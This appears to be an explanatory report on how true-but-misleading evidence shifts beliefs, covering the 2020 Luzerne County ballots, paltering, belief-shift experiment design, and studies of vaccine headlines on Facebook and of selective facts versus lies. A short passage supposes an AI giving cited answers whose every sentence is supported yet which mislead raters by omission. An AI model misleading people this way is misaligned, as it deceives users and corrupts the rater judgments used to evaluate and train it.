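# How much true-but-misleading evidence changes people's judgments, and what that means for rating AI answers with citations

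## What makes a true statement misleading, and what does a belief-shift experiment measure?

Evidence can be entirely accurate and still leave a reader with a false belief. Readers infer more than the text states, so a writer can mislead them by choosing which true facts to report. Psychologists and political scientists study this effect by showing people the content and measuring how much their beliefs change. Their methods are also relevant to AI systems that answer questions with quotations and links, because genuine quotations can mislead too.

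### Nine ballots in Luzerne County

In September 2020, before the November US presidential election, a temporary election worker in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, threw away nine military absentee ballots. Seven were loose, and all seven were votes for Donald Trump. The other two were in sealed envelopes, so nobody knew which candidate they were for. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General later reviewed the incident in *A Report of Investigation Into the Department's Release of Public Statements* (2024).

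In an interview for Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), the computational social scientist Jennifer Allen called the story the most popular on Facebook in the run-up to the election. She said it was a real story, but the headline did not mention that there were nine votes in total, seven of them for Trump. Her statement is the only evidence here for that ranking. Headlines of the kind she describes are easy to find. The Daily Wire's *FEDS*, for example, has a headline ending "All Opened Ballots Were Cast For Trump." The headline is correct, but the numbers appear only in the body of the article.

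Some people concluded much more than that. CNN (2020) reported that Trump and his campaign were presenting the incident as proof of widespread voter fraud. Commenters on a South Korean Facebook post about the ballots took the incident as proof that the Democrats had cheated, according to BOOM's *Were Ballots Found In The Trash In Pennsylvania?* (2020), a fact-check from the news agency AFP. The comments are weak evidence of the headline's effect, because the post's Korean text also falsely claimed that investigators had found only Trump votes, and because people who comment are not typical readers.

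The headline states that someone discarded ballots and that the opened ones were for Trump. A reader may conclude that someone threw out Trump votes on purpose, in numbers that could matter, though the text doesn't say either. It leaves out two facts that would have blocked this inference: there were nine ballots, and the worker had probably made a mistake. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that "selective details" in the prosecutors' first statement and a follow-up letter suggested an intentional crime, when the department's leaders already knew that the worker was mentally impaired, appeared to have acted by mistake and would probably not face charges.

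### Falsehoods, selective evidence and paltering

A falsehood is content that states something untrue. WHYY's *How 9 mistakenly discarded ballots in Luzerne County, Pa., fueled Trump's 2020 lies about elections* records that at one campaign stop Trump spoke of "thousands of ballots" in dumpsters, which was false. The first official statement is harder to classify. David Freed, the federal prosecutor for the district, announced that all nine ballots were votes for Trump. The same day his office, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, changed the count to seven for Trump and two unknown in its *Revised Statement Of U.S. Attorney Freed On Inquiry Into Reports* (2020). The two unknown ballots were sealed and may also have been votes for Trump, but Freed was wrong to report them as known.

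A person who repeats a false story in good faith is not lying under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, which requires a liar to believe that her statement is untrue.

True-but-misleading content makes accurate claims but leads typical readers towards a false or unwarranted conclusion. One careless reader's mistake does not make a text misleading, and the author's own view of what she meant does not settle the matter. Whether a text is misleading depends on what typical readers conclude from it, so finding out requires studying readers.

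The most common way to produce true-but-misleading content is selective evidence, which means presenting accurate evidence that supports one side and leaving out the evidence against it. In *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) did this for an experiment, using a language model to build positive or negative articles from factual statements in mainstream news.

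Paltering is the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from lying by commission and lying by omission, using the example of a man selling a car with a faulty transmission. He lies by commission if he claims that the transmission works great, and by omission if he keeps quiet about it. He palters if, when asked how the car runs, he truthfully replies that he drove it to the coast last weekend and lets the buyer infer that it runs well.

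People also mislead with true statements when they mean well. Tay, Hurlstone and colleagues give an example in *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation*. The American Diabetes Association's website answered the question of whether too much sugar causes diabetes with "not so simple", then explained genetics and other causes. Each explanation is true on its own, but together they can lead readers to underestimate how much a high-sugar diet contributes to diabetes.

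Every text leaves out nearly everything, so omission alone is not a sign of deceit. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), a study of automated misinformation detection, sorts the omissions in a body of news into eight types, including missing background, missing comparative data and missing viewpoints. One type, the simplifying of complex issues, appeared more often in the real news than in the fake. An omission matters if the missing fact would change the reader's conclusion. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) applies roughly this test to news previews, the picture and headline that social media users see before they click. It counts a preview as misleading by omission if the preview leads to a different interpretation than the full article does.

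Four forms come up again and again. The first three examples below are invented; the fourth paraphrases a real headline.

| Form | The true statement | What the writer left out |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted base rate | Of the hospital's 100 flu patients, 60 had had the flu vaccine. | So had 90% of the town. |
| Omitted contrary study | In a trial with 40 patients, the supplement relieved migraine. | In a later trial with 2,000 patients, it did nothing. |
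| Quotation cut from its context | One reviewer called the drug "remarkably effective". | Her sentence continued: "in mice, and useless in people". |
| Suggestive juxtaposition | A doctor died two weeks after his COVID-19 vaccination. | Nobody had established the cause of death. |

Omitting the base rate can reverse the conclusion a reader draws. Suppose the town has 10,000 people. Of the 9,000 who were vaccinated, 60 went to hospital, or about 0.67%. Of the 1,000 who were not, 40 did, or 4%. The unvaccinated were six times as likely to go to hospital, yet a reader who sees only that 60 of the 100 patients were vaccinated may well conclude that the vaccine is useless or harmful.

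The doctor's story comes from MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). The reporters acknowledged in the body of their article that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who scroll past a headline never read that far.

### The basic experiment

To test whether content of this sort changes beliefs, researchers start with a statement that people can believe to different degrees, such as "Somebody in Luzerne County threw those ballots away on purpose." Each participant rates the statement from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). A computer then randomly assigns each participant to read either the content being tested or, in the control group, a neutral text. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again on the same scale.

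Suppose that those who saw the ballot headline went from an average of 30 to an average of 48, while the control group, who read about postage rates, went from 30 to 33. The belief shift is the change among the readers less the change in the control group:

(48 − 30) − (33 − 30) = 15 points.

We subtract the 3 because people asked the same question twice give different answers for reasons unrelated to the headline. Some have thought about it in the meantime, some guess what the researchers hope to see, and some put the marker in a different place. These changes happen in the control group too. With enough participants, random assignment makes the two groups much alike in party, age, education and everything else, so a gap between them at the end beyond what chance would produce must come from what they read.

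*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations with AI that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, uses this design. In the first of its two experiments, with 1,290 participants, belief in the conspiracy theory that each person discussed began at an average of 81.8 out of 100. From so high a start, random wobble has more room to go down than up, and a researcher without a control group could easily mistake the wobble for persuasion. The second experiment, with 903 participants, had such a group, and two of the treatments left belief 13.2 and 10.3 points lower than it was there. The analysis is a refinement of the subtraction above, a regression of this form:

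belief after = a + b × (1 if treated, 0 if control) + c × belief before + error.

The coefficient b is the belief shift, now corrected for any chance difference in where the two groups began.

A shift in belief does not by itself show that anyone was misled, because good evidence shifts beliefs too. *Just the Facts* repeated the analysis for the 663 people whose chosen theory was false or mostly false, because losing belief in something partly true is not clearly an improvement. The two effects were slightly larger in this group, at 14.0 and 12.4 points. An average can also hide who moved, since a shift of 15 points may mean that everybody moved by 15, or that a quarter of readers moved by 60 and the others not at all.

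The first measurement can reveal the experiment's purpose, as when participants answer a question about vaccines just before seeing a headline about vaccines. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by using vaccine attitudes that participants had reported earlier to the recruitment platform. Other researchers skip the first measurement and compare the groups only at the end. Random assignment allows this, but the estimate is usually less precise.

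What a belief-shift experiment measures depends on which texts it compares. Tay and colleagues gave one group a neutral article about fair trade. A second group read a version with insinuations against the middlemen, none of them literally false, and a third read the same insinuations with the false claims spelled out. Comparing either version with the neutral article measures that version's effect, while comparing the two versions measures how much the explicit falsehoods add.

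The belief shift can be used to calculate an item's effect per view, which is the average shift from seeing it once, and its total effect, which is that average multiplied by the number of people who saw it. An item with a smaller effect per view can have a larger total effect if more people see it. MIT Sloan reports that in a study of vaccine stories on Facebook, misinformation flagged by fact-checkers did more harm per view, but unflagged misleading stories did more harm in total because far more people saw them.

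### Why not ask whether the headline is accurate?

Much research on misinformation uses a simpler question. *Quantifying the impact of persuasiveness, cautiousness and prior beliefs in (mis)information sharing* (2024) reproduces the wording from well-known experiments by Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. In those experiments, 2,644 people saw 24 headlines, half reliable and half misleading, and answered "how accurate is the claim in the above headline" on a four-level scale from "not at all" to "very".

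If readers are asked how accurate the Daily Wire headline is, one who has concluded that Democrats are stealing the election should answer "very accurate", and so should one who concluded nothing. Both answers are correct, so the researcher can't use them to tell the two readers apart. The accuracy question is about the claim in the text, but the problem with true-but-misleading content is a different claim that the reader inferred.

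Perceived accuracy can also change without a matching change in intentions. In their third experiment, de Saint Laurent and colleagues showed people the same false anti-vaccine headlines several times. Repetition made the headlines seem more accurate but barely changed people's intentions to get vaccinated. Opinions about vaccine safety may have shifted unobserved, since a headline can change a belief without changing an intention. In *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) criticize their field on these grounds for focusing too much on perceived accuracy and too little on the beliefs, attitudes and intentions that people form in response to misinformation.

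Some misleading effects don't come from a specific claim, so it would be hard to say which sentence a fact-checker should mark as wrong. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave people articles with a photograph of one of the protagonists. They found that the headline affected readers' impressions of the face even when it referred to somebody else.

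### Raters, cited answers and support

A rater scores AI answers or picks the better of two. Developers use these judgments to evaluate a model, and often to train it so that later versions produce more of what raters liked. In this report, approval means the score or preference a rater gives an answer. A cited answer is an AI answer that quotes or links to sources. Support means that a source contains what the answer attributes to it, which a rater can check.

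Without support, a reader cannot trace a claim. But support only means that the claim matches the cited page, and the claim can still be false. An AI that reported "all nine ballots were cast for Trump", with a link to Freed's first statement, would have given a fully supported claim that Freed's own office withdrew within the day.

An answer can also mislead when every sentence in it is true and supported by its citation. Suppose someone asks whether there was fraud with Pennsylvania's mail ballots in 2020, and the answer says in two sentences that the FBI recovered discarded military ballots in Luzerne County and that every opened ballot was a vote for Trump. The first sentence links to the corrected official statement and the second to the Daily Wire article. Both are true, and a rater who follows the links can confirm them. If she reads further, she will also learn that there were nine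 ballots and that a state official called the incident a "bad error" and not intentional fraud, but she doesn't need to read further to check support. Neither page mentions that the Justice Department decided before Election Day to bring no charges.

A belief-shift experiment can measure how an answer's omissions affect readers' beliefs. One group reads the answer as it stands, another reads it with the omitted evidence restored, and the difference in average belief between the groups is the answer's misleading effect. A rater also reads the answer, so it may already have shifted her beliefs in the same way. The next questions are how large the shift is and whether a rater would notice it.

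## What did the Facebook vaccine study find?

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published the best-known estimate of the harm done by true-but-misleading content in *Science* in May 2024. They tested how headlines about COVID-19 vaccines changed Americans' willingness to get vaccinated, and combined the results with data on what Facebook's US users saw in the first three months of 2021. Misinformation flagged by fact-checkers did more harm per view, but the researchers estimated that unflagged stories that made the vaccines look dangerous did 46 times as much harm in total because they reached far more people.

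### The doctor who died after his vaccination

The most viewed of the unflagged stories was about Gregory Michael, a 56-year-old obstetrician in Miami Beach. He got his first dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 19, 2020, went into hospital three days later and died on January 3, according to NBC Miami's *Local Doctor Who Passed Away After Vaccine Shot Died of Natural Causes*. He had immune thrombocytopenia, a disorder in which the body attacks its own platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. The Chicago Tribune republished the South Florida Sun Sentinel's article about his death under a headline that began "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine" and added that the CDC, the US public health agency, was investigating why.

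The headline received 54.9 million views, according to MIT Sloan, more than six times as many as all the flagged items together. Facebook counted nearly 54 million US users who viewed the article, making it the most viewed link in the country that quarter. Facebook shelved its report on the most viewed posts of early 2021 and released it in August only after the New York Times revealed that it existed, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook's Most Viewed Article In Early 2021 Raised Doubt About COVID Vaccine* (2021). Several accounts that regularly cast doubt on vaccination had shared the link. Because the article was factual, it did not break Facebook's rules against false information about vaccines.

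Investigators never settled whether the vaccine caused the death. An official at the medical examiner's office classed the death as natural and wrote that there was "no medical certainty" that the shot caused the disorder, according to Associated Press' *Coroner* (2021). NBC Miami reports that the examiner lacked evidence to show whether the vaccine contributed. The evidence therefore didn't justify concluding that the vaccine killed Michael, though nobody has shown that conclusion to be false. Even if the vaccine did kill him, one death among millions of vaccinated people is very weak evidence of danger to the reader, and the headline doesn't indicate how many people had taken the vaccine without harm.

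Researchers disagree about whether to call a headline like this misinformation. Pulitzer Center's *A Field’s Dilemmas* (2024) reports that the American Psychological Association used this one as a prime example in a statement on health misinformation, and that more than half of 150 experts in a 2023 survey agreed, or tended to agree, that clickbait headlines count as misinformation. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, objects to sweeping "everything into this term" and doesn't find the term useful for the Tribune story. The experiments' results don't depend on the label, because they measure how a headline affects its readers.

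### Two experiments on headlines

In the first experiment, according to the vaccine news site VaccineNation, 8,603 Americans on the survey platform Lucid said how willing they were to take a COVID-19 vaccine before and after seeing one post. Some saw a neutral post, and the rest saw one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing a single piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average.

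This average did not differ significantly by age, gender, party, vaccination status or how willing people had been at the start. But some of the debunked posts lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated much more than others. The researchers concluded that falsity alone was not enough to lower intentions, so something else in the content must have contributed.

To find out what predicts a headline's effect, the researchers ran the same procedure with 10,122 Americans and 90 vaccine articles that had been popular on Facebook. A separate group rated how surprising, plausible and familiar each headline was, which political party it favored, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was harmful or helpful to a person's health. Using separate raters makes sense because someone who has just been frightened by a headline may call it alarming for that reason, and the score would then partly measure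 the effect it is supposed to predict.

The researchers analyzed the results with a random-effects meta-regression. In an ordinary regression on survey data each person is one data point, but here each headline is one. In simplified form, the regression looks for features that predict a headline's effect on intentions:

effect of a headline = a + b × (harm it suggests) + c × (1 if false, 0 if not) + u + e.

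The term u covers real differences between headlines that the listed features don't explain, and e covers sampling error, which is considerable. If each participant saw one item, as in the first experiment, then on average no more than 112 people saw each of the 90 headlines, too few to measure an effect of a point or two precisely. A regression over all the headlines can still detect a pattern that would not be visible in the data for any one of them.

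The only feature that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. False headlines lowered vaccination intentions more than true ones when the researchers looked at falsity alone, but when they put falsity and suggested harm into the same regression, only suggested harm was a significant predictor. Whether the headline came from a mainstream newspaper or a low-quality site also made no significant difference.

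False headlines can lower vaccination intentions more than true ones on average, even if falsity itself has no effect. As an invented example, suppose raters score each headline's suggested harm from 0 to 10, and each point lowers intentions by 0.2 percentage points, whether the headline is true or false. If false headlines average a score of 7 and true ones a score of 3, the false ones lower intentions by 1.4 percentage points and the true ones by 0.6, a difference of 0.8. But a false headline and a true one with the same harm score lower intentions by the same amount.

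Lying still gives a writer an advantage, because someone who makes things up can claim any amount of harm, while an honest reporter is limited to the deaths that occurred. The regression removes this advantage by comparing headlines at the same level of suggested harm, so flagged misinformation could be stronger per view even though falsity had no significant additional effect. The coefficient on falsity may also differ from zero by an amount too small to detect with this many headlines. And nobody assigned falsity at random to these headlines, which differed in many other ways. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues made a more direct comparison in their 2025 experiment on selective facts.

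The experiments have two limits that carry over into everything the researchers built on them. The first is that participants reported only their intentions, in the same survey in which they saw the headline, whereas many Americans in January 2021 had to wait weeks or months for a vaccination appointment. An effect that wore off within days would count in full in the experiment but prevent few vaccinations. This weakness is common in the field. Pulitzer Center cites a review of 759 misinformation studies, of which less than 1% measured how participants later behaved. The same article quotes the political scientist Thomas Wood, whose experiments with corrections changed what people believed but not whether they got vaccinated. Correcting a claim is different from exposing people to one, but his results are a reason to doubt that a change in survey answers carries over fully into behavior.

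An alternative is to use data on actual vaccinations, which avoids the gap between intention and action. *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024) does this with an epidemic model that combines county-level data on antivaccine tweets, vaccinations and COVID cases. But the counties were not randomly assigned to see the tweets, and counties where people post against vaccines probably differ from others in ways that also affect vaccination.

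The other limit is that a fair report of a real side effect would also suggest harm and might also put people off vaccination. Walsh reports in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news* that headlines suggesting harm lowered intentions to vaccinate whether or not evidence supported the suggestion. The experiments therefore measure the total drop in intentions, and only an unknown part of that drop came from false or unwarranted conclusions.

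### From 130 headlines to 13,206 links

The two experiments covered 130 headlines, a tiny part of what people saw. For the rest, the researchers used Social Science One, a large data set that Facebook had released to academics. In it they found 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines that dated from the first three months of 2021 and that users had shared publicly more than 100 times. Their estimate then took four steps:

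1. They took the measured effects of the 130 headlines and what these showed about the features that matter.
2. With the help of crowd ratings and a language model, they predicted the effect per view of each of the 13,206 links.
3. They multiplied each link's predicted effect by the number of views that it had on Facebook.
4. They added up the results and divided by Facebook's 233 million US users.

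As a formula, with i standing for each link in turn:

total effect = Σ (views of link i × effect per view of link i)

average effect per user = total effect ÷ number of users.

The multiplication follows from the researchers' definition of impact, quoted in *Study*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center: "People must see it, and, when seen, it must affect their behavior." An article has no total effect if nobody opens it, however persuasive it is, or if fifty million people view it and none change their behavior.

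The study measured the effects of 130 headlines and used them to predict the effects of 13,206 links, about a hundred for each headline tested. Random errors in the predictions will largely cancel out over so many links, but a systematic error would remain, such as the model always rating stories about individual deaths as more frightening than people find them. A few links also had enormous audiences. The doctor story alone accounted for 2% of all the views in the data, so an error in its predicted effect matters more than errors in thousands of obscure links.

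Seeing a headline in a survey also differs from seeing it on Facebook. Participants in the experiments were shown the post and knew that questions would follow. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) counts a view whenever content appears in someone's Feed, and many of those people will have scrolled on without reading it. If the study's data counted views similarly, the predictions overstate the effect of a typical view. The estimated harm would then be too large for both flagged and unflagged links, but the ratio between them would not change much.

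The data also left out every post without a link, including videos, photos and plain text posted directly on Facebook. Facebook reported in August 2021 that fewer than 13% of content views in the US News Feed were of posts with links (Stepanov, 2021, *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report*). That share had fallen to 1.1% by the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta, so a repeat of the study today would miss nearly everything people see in the feed.

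Allen, Watts and Rand treat their estimate as a lower bound for this reason. The missing posts support that view, because any vaccine-skeptical photos and videos would add to the total. But the total could still be too high for other reasons, such as intentions fading or people scrolling past headlines. The missing posts might also change the 46-fold ratio. News outlets have good reason to post links because they want readers to visit their sites, while a person who believes that the vaccine contains microchips can say so in a photo caption. If flagged claims made up a larger share of photos and text than of links, the true gap was narrower than the study found.

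### Why the weaker stories did more harm

The links in the data received 2.7 billion views. Flagged items accounted for 8.7 million of these, or 0.3%, and sites rated low-credibility accounted for 5.1%. According to CIDRAP, flagged misinformation lowered the average US user's vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points, while unflagged vaccine-skeptical stories lowered them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much.

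The smaller number, 0.05 points, lies between two estimates based on views per user. Flagged links received 8.7 million views among 233 million users, or about 0.037 views per user, so at most one user in 27 saw any flagged link. The debunked posts in the first experiment lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 points each, which gives an average drop of about 0.056 points per user (0.037 × 1.5). An effect of 1.3 points per view gives an average drop of 0.048.

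The ratio gives a rough minimum for the number of views the unflagged skeptical stories had. If they had been as harmful per view as the flagged ones, they would have needed 46 times as many views, or about 400 million, to do 46 times the harm. They were less harmful per view, so they must have had more views than that. This agrees with CIDRAP's description of hundreds of millions of views.

| | Flagged misinformation | Unflagged vaccine-skeptical stories |
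|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | more than 400 million (implied) |
| Views per US user | 0.04 | more than 1.7 (implied) |
| Effect per view | about −1.3 points (implied) | weaker than that |
| Average effect per US user | −0.05 points | −2.28 points |

A typical flagged item lowered vaccination intentions more per view than a typical unflagged one, but the unflagged stories made up for this by reaching more people. The doctor story, for example, had 0.24 views per user. Its headline would have matched the combined effect of all the flagged items if it had lowered intentions by 0.21 points per view, about a sixth of the effect of a typical flagged item.

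The 46-fold ratio compares stories that Facebook's fact-checking program flagged with stories it didn't. Some accounts of the study treat this as a comparison of lies with truth, including CIDRAP's headline, which refers to "outright lies", but the categories don't match that closely. Fact-checkers flagged some items as out of context or as a mixture rather than as false, and an item that takes a fact out of context can be accurate in every word. An unflagged story may also be false, because fact-checkers can't check everything.

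The program also affected the ratio, because Facebook showed flagged links to fewer people. VaccineNation reports that the researchers attribute the low exposure to some combination of this demotion and a small initial audience, but could not say how much each contributed. To explain the entire gap, demotion would have had to remove about 98% of the views that flagged links would otherwise have had, which seems unlikely. But the ratio would have been lower than 46 on a platform that didn't demote them.

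A harder problem is that the formula gives the last alarming headline a user saw the same effect as the first. The average user had about 12 views of vaccine links in those three months, but each participant in the experiments saw only one item, so the experiments can't justify this assumption. If someone has already decided against the vaccine after three stories about deaths, a fourth can't lower their intention much further. If later stories do have less effect, the estimates are too high, and probably more so for unflagged stories, which people saw more often. Repetition could instead strengthen the effect, though it barely changed intentions in de Saint Laurent and colleagues' experiment.

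The most extreme assumption is that only the first alarming story a person sees has any effect. In that case, the number of people matters, not the number of views. Facebook counted nearly 54 million users who saw the unflagged doctor story, while the flagged items can have reached at most 8.7 million people, and fewer if some people saw two. The unflagged stories would still have affected at least six times as many people, so they would have done more total harm unless their effect per person was less than a sixth as strong. The finding that unflagged stories did more harm is therefore much more reliable than the figure of 46.

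In the Pulitzer Center's article, Nyhan suggests that the harms of misinformation are probably concentrated among people who consume "tons and tons" of it. A family that sees flagged stories every day and refuses all vaccines for years would barely affect an average over 233 million users.

By this estimate, if a platform had removed every link its fact-checkers flagged, it would have raised vaccination intentions by only 0.05 points and prevented only a small part of the harm. A fact-checker who looked up the doctor's headline would have found that a doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination and that the CDC was investigating. The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that gives a slightly misleading answer to millions of people.

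### The estimate of three million vaccinations

The study's most quoted estimate is that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-skeptical stories. It is based on the 2.28 points. If that means 2.28 of every 100 users gave up the intention to get vaccinated, then 5.3 million of the 233 million users did. Not everyone who intends to get vaccinated does so, and Pulitzer Center reports that the team used existing data on how often people act on such intentions. To arrive at 3 million, a little over half of the 5.3 million would have had to follow through. At the same rate, the flagged items would have prevented about 65,000 vaccinations.

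MIT Sloan calls this analysis exploratory and puts the number at "as many as" 3 million. Allen calls it a "back-of-the-envelope estimate" in an interview with Penn Engineering. The estimate is uncertain because every earlier step is uncertain, from the survey answers to the predicted effects and the sum over repeated views. In addition, the rate at which people who intend to get vaccinated actually do so may not hold for people whose intention rose or fell because of a headline. They may be the least committed, and the least likely to have gotten vaccinated anyway.

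The estimate also assumes that nothing would have taken the stories' place. Michigan Public notes that many news outlets covered Michael's death. Without those links on Facebook, some of the people who saw them would have heard about his death on television or from a neighbor, and some would still have skipped the vaccine because of it.

People tend to drop these qualifications when they repeat the result. Walsh quotes Allen as saying that the people who saw the content were 2.3 percentage points less likely to get vaccinated. But the study's figure is an average over all of Facebook's US users, including those who saw none of the stories, and it refers to whether people would have said they intended to get vaccinated.

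## Shown once each, do selective facts change minds as much as falsehoods?

On Facebook, flagged misinformation lowered vaccination intentions more per view than unflagged stories did. But the false headlines also differed from the true ones in other ways, especially in how much harm they suggested. Researchers can isolate the effect of falsity by writing true and false versions of the same story and randomly assigning readers to one. In the most direct experiment of this kind, the false versions changed readers' views no more than selective facts did. Other experiments made looser comparisons, with results ranging from true content persuading more to neither having a measurable effect.

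### One event, told with facts or with lies

Allen and colleagues had language models write positive and negative news articles that made their case with selected facts, exaggerations or fabrications. Lying had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than the effect of selected facts.

Two members of the team, Amir Tohidi and Samar Haider, had already run an experiment that shows how to build articles like these, described in *Investigating the Impact of Media Bias on News Readers* (Gardiner, Tohidi and Haider, 2024). The researchers gathered different publishers' reports on the Federal Reserve's March 2023 announcement that it was raising interest rates. GPT-4 labeled every sentence as a fact, an opinion or a quotation, and as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers then grouped facts with similar meanings and kept the most informative ones from each group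 to reduce repetition in the articles.

GPT wrote the articles with a positive selection from 16 positive facts and those with a negative selection from 16 negative ones. Tohidi and Haider varied the framing separately. For a positive framing, for example, they added four positive quotations and opinions and asked for a positive tone. They combined three kinds of selection with three of framing but left out the two combinations in which the facts and the tone conflicted, because real news rarely looks like that. This left seven articles. Reading a single slightly slanted article changed how people saw the event, and negative articles had a stronger effect than positive ones.

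In a design with positive and negative articles, a simple measure of influence is the gap between their readers:

gap = average opinion after the positive article − average opinion after the negative article.

A researcher can calculate this gap for selected facts and again for fabrications. If fabrications change minds more, the gap should be wider for them.

A finding of "no larger" is weaker than a finding of "equal", because comparing two gaps is less precise than measuring one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 500 people read each article and answer on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95% margin of error is about 3.1 points for a single gap, but about 4.4 points for the difference between two gaps, because the difference includes the random errors of both. If both gaps came out at 10 points, lies could still have an advantage of about 4 points without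 the experiment detecting it.

Even with that allowance, a large effect from selected facts is remarkable, because neither group read anything untrue. If a question has a correct answer and the two groups' averages end up 10 points apart, at least one average must be off by 5 points or more. Feelings, and opinions about whether a policy is good, may have no correct answer, in which case a gap shows that people were influenced but not that anyone is mistaken.

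The result also depends on how many true facts a slanted writer has to choose from. Tohidi and Haider could find 16 favorable and 16 unfavorable facts about a rise in interest rates, because it helps savers and hurts borrowers. Someone who wants to convince people that a vaccine contains microchips has no such facts and must lie. The experiment is therefore evidence about subjects where both sides have many true facts to cite, which includes most political news.

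### Messages written to be true

A larger set of experiments seems at first to point the other way. *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,607 participants in total. Two used a "persuasion game", in which people wrote and evaluated persuasive messages, and two used an "attention game", with messages designed to catch the eye. Both people and language models supplied messages. Messages written to be truthful were more persuasive than those written to be false, and people were more willing to share them.

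How persuasive a message was depended mainly on how true it seemed. Sharing depended mostly on positive emotion and social engagement. *Truth Wins*, the preprint, concluded that "in the marketplace of ideas, truth wins". The published version says truth has "a competitive edge", which better describes a difference between averages.

But "written to be true" describes what the writer was trying to do. Unlike "selectively true", it covers messages that report the contrary evidence as well as messages that omit it. The invented migraine supplement, for example, helped in a trial with 40 patients and did nothing in a later trial with 2,000. One truthful writer might report both trials, while another, who wants to persuade, might report only the small one. Both messages count as written to be true, although the second would mislead most readers. A writer told to lie might claim that the supplement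 cured all 2,000 patients.

Fay and colleagues compared truthful messages with lies like the last one. They did not separate balanced messages from selective ones, so their results don't show how much of the truthful messages' advantage came from those that left out the other side. A message written to be true may also contain a falsehood, because a sincere writer can be wrong.

Their finding about perceived truth suggests that selective facts should persuade at least as well as lies, if seeming true is what makes a message persuasive. Readers often notice lies, but a selective message contains no false statement for them to notice. According to *People Prefer the Truth on Social Media* (2026), a column about the research, participants were "pretty good" at telling true statements from untrue ones, even when a language model had written them. Allen and colleagues also found that selective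 facts persuade at least as well as lies, but nobody tested this in the persuasion game, so it remains an inference there.

Truth may be more persuasive than falsehood in conversation as well, though in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) the advantage was smaller for AI persuaders than for human ones.

### What people expect to persuade

People expect truth to have a bigger advantage than it sometimes does. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) first asked 1,011 Americans about three everyday scenes. In one, a car seller tells a buyer that no dog has ever ridden in the car. Participants judged how likely the listener was to believe the statement if it was true and if it was false. In every scene, they expected the true version to be more likely to be believed, by 19 to 26 percentage points. The words were identical in both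 versions, so participants must have thought that liars give themselves away.

The economists then tested such expectations in a laboratory. Each of 100 students in San Diego recorded two 30-second videos. For one, the student saw a headline and picture from the New York Times and described the event. For the other, the screen was blank and the student could make up an event. Students could earn $10 for each video that convinced a viewer it was about real news. Then 193 people recruited online each watched 20 videos and guessed which speakers were telling the truth, with $5 at stake.

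The students expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones. Viewers actually believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones. Overall, they judged 52% of the videos correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These viewers did worse than Fay and colleagues' readers, probably because they had so little information. Someone who hears about an unfamiliar plane crash for 30 seconds can judge only whether the story sounds plausible and whether the speaker seems honest, while someone who reads a claim about a familiar subject can compare it with what she knows. The two experiments also measured different judgments, since a viewer who decides that a speaker is honest may have no opinion about the event.

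The expectation that truth persuades also affects what people choose to say. In a third experiment, 276 students each recorded one video in which they could describe real news or invent some. When payment depended on convincing a viewer, and a believed lie paid double, 33% lied. The share was 81% when lying still paid double but the students no longer had to convince anyone. Most were evidently willing to lie for money but doubted that viewers would believe them.

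Gneezy and Serra-Garcia let participants choose only between telling the truth and making something up. Outside the laboratory, people can also palter, or mislead with true statements, and this should appeal to those who think lies can be detected. A seller who thinks this and wants to hide a faulty transmission has a good reason to look for a true statement that will hide it.

### Headlines with no measurable effect

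de Saint Laurent and colleagues tested false and true vaccine headlines and found that neither changed what people intended to do. In their first study, in June 2021, 1,269 unvaccinated people from six mostly English-speaking countries each saw three headlines. In two of the groups, one of the three was an invented story for or against COVID-19 vaccines. One told of a former Pfizer employee who was about to reveal dangerous side effects when he was in a fatal crash. In the control group all three headlines were true and neutral.

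Participants then rated their agreement with "I intend to get a COVID-19 vaccine" from 1 to 7. The average was 4.99 after an anti-vaccine story, 5.01 after a pro-vaccine story and 4.96 in the control group.

The second study is closer to the question here because its headlines were true. The researchers showed each of 646 new participants one accurate headline for or against the vaccines, again with two neutral ones. One anti-vaccine headline was "AstraZeneca vaccine advice unlikely to change despite rate of rare clots 'doubling'". Readers who aren't told how rare the clots were can't tell whether a doubling matters, so the headline is similar to the earlier example of an omitted base rate. The true anti-vaccine headlines had no significant effect either. Among people with neutral attitudes to the vaccines, the average intention was 4.58 after a true anti-vaccine headline, 4.41 after a false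 one and 4.37 in the control group.

The true pro-vaccine headlines may have backfired. Intentions to get vaccinated were slightly lower after them than in the control group, though the overall comparison narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers suspect the headlines reminded people of side effects, which were in the news at the time.

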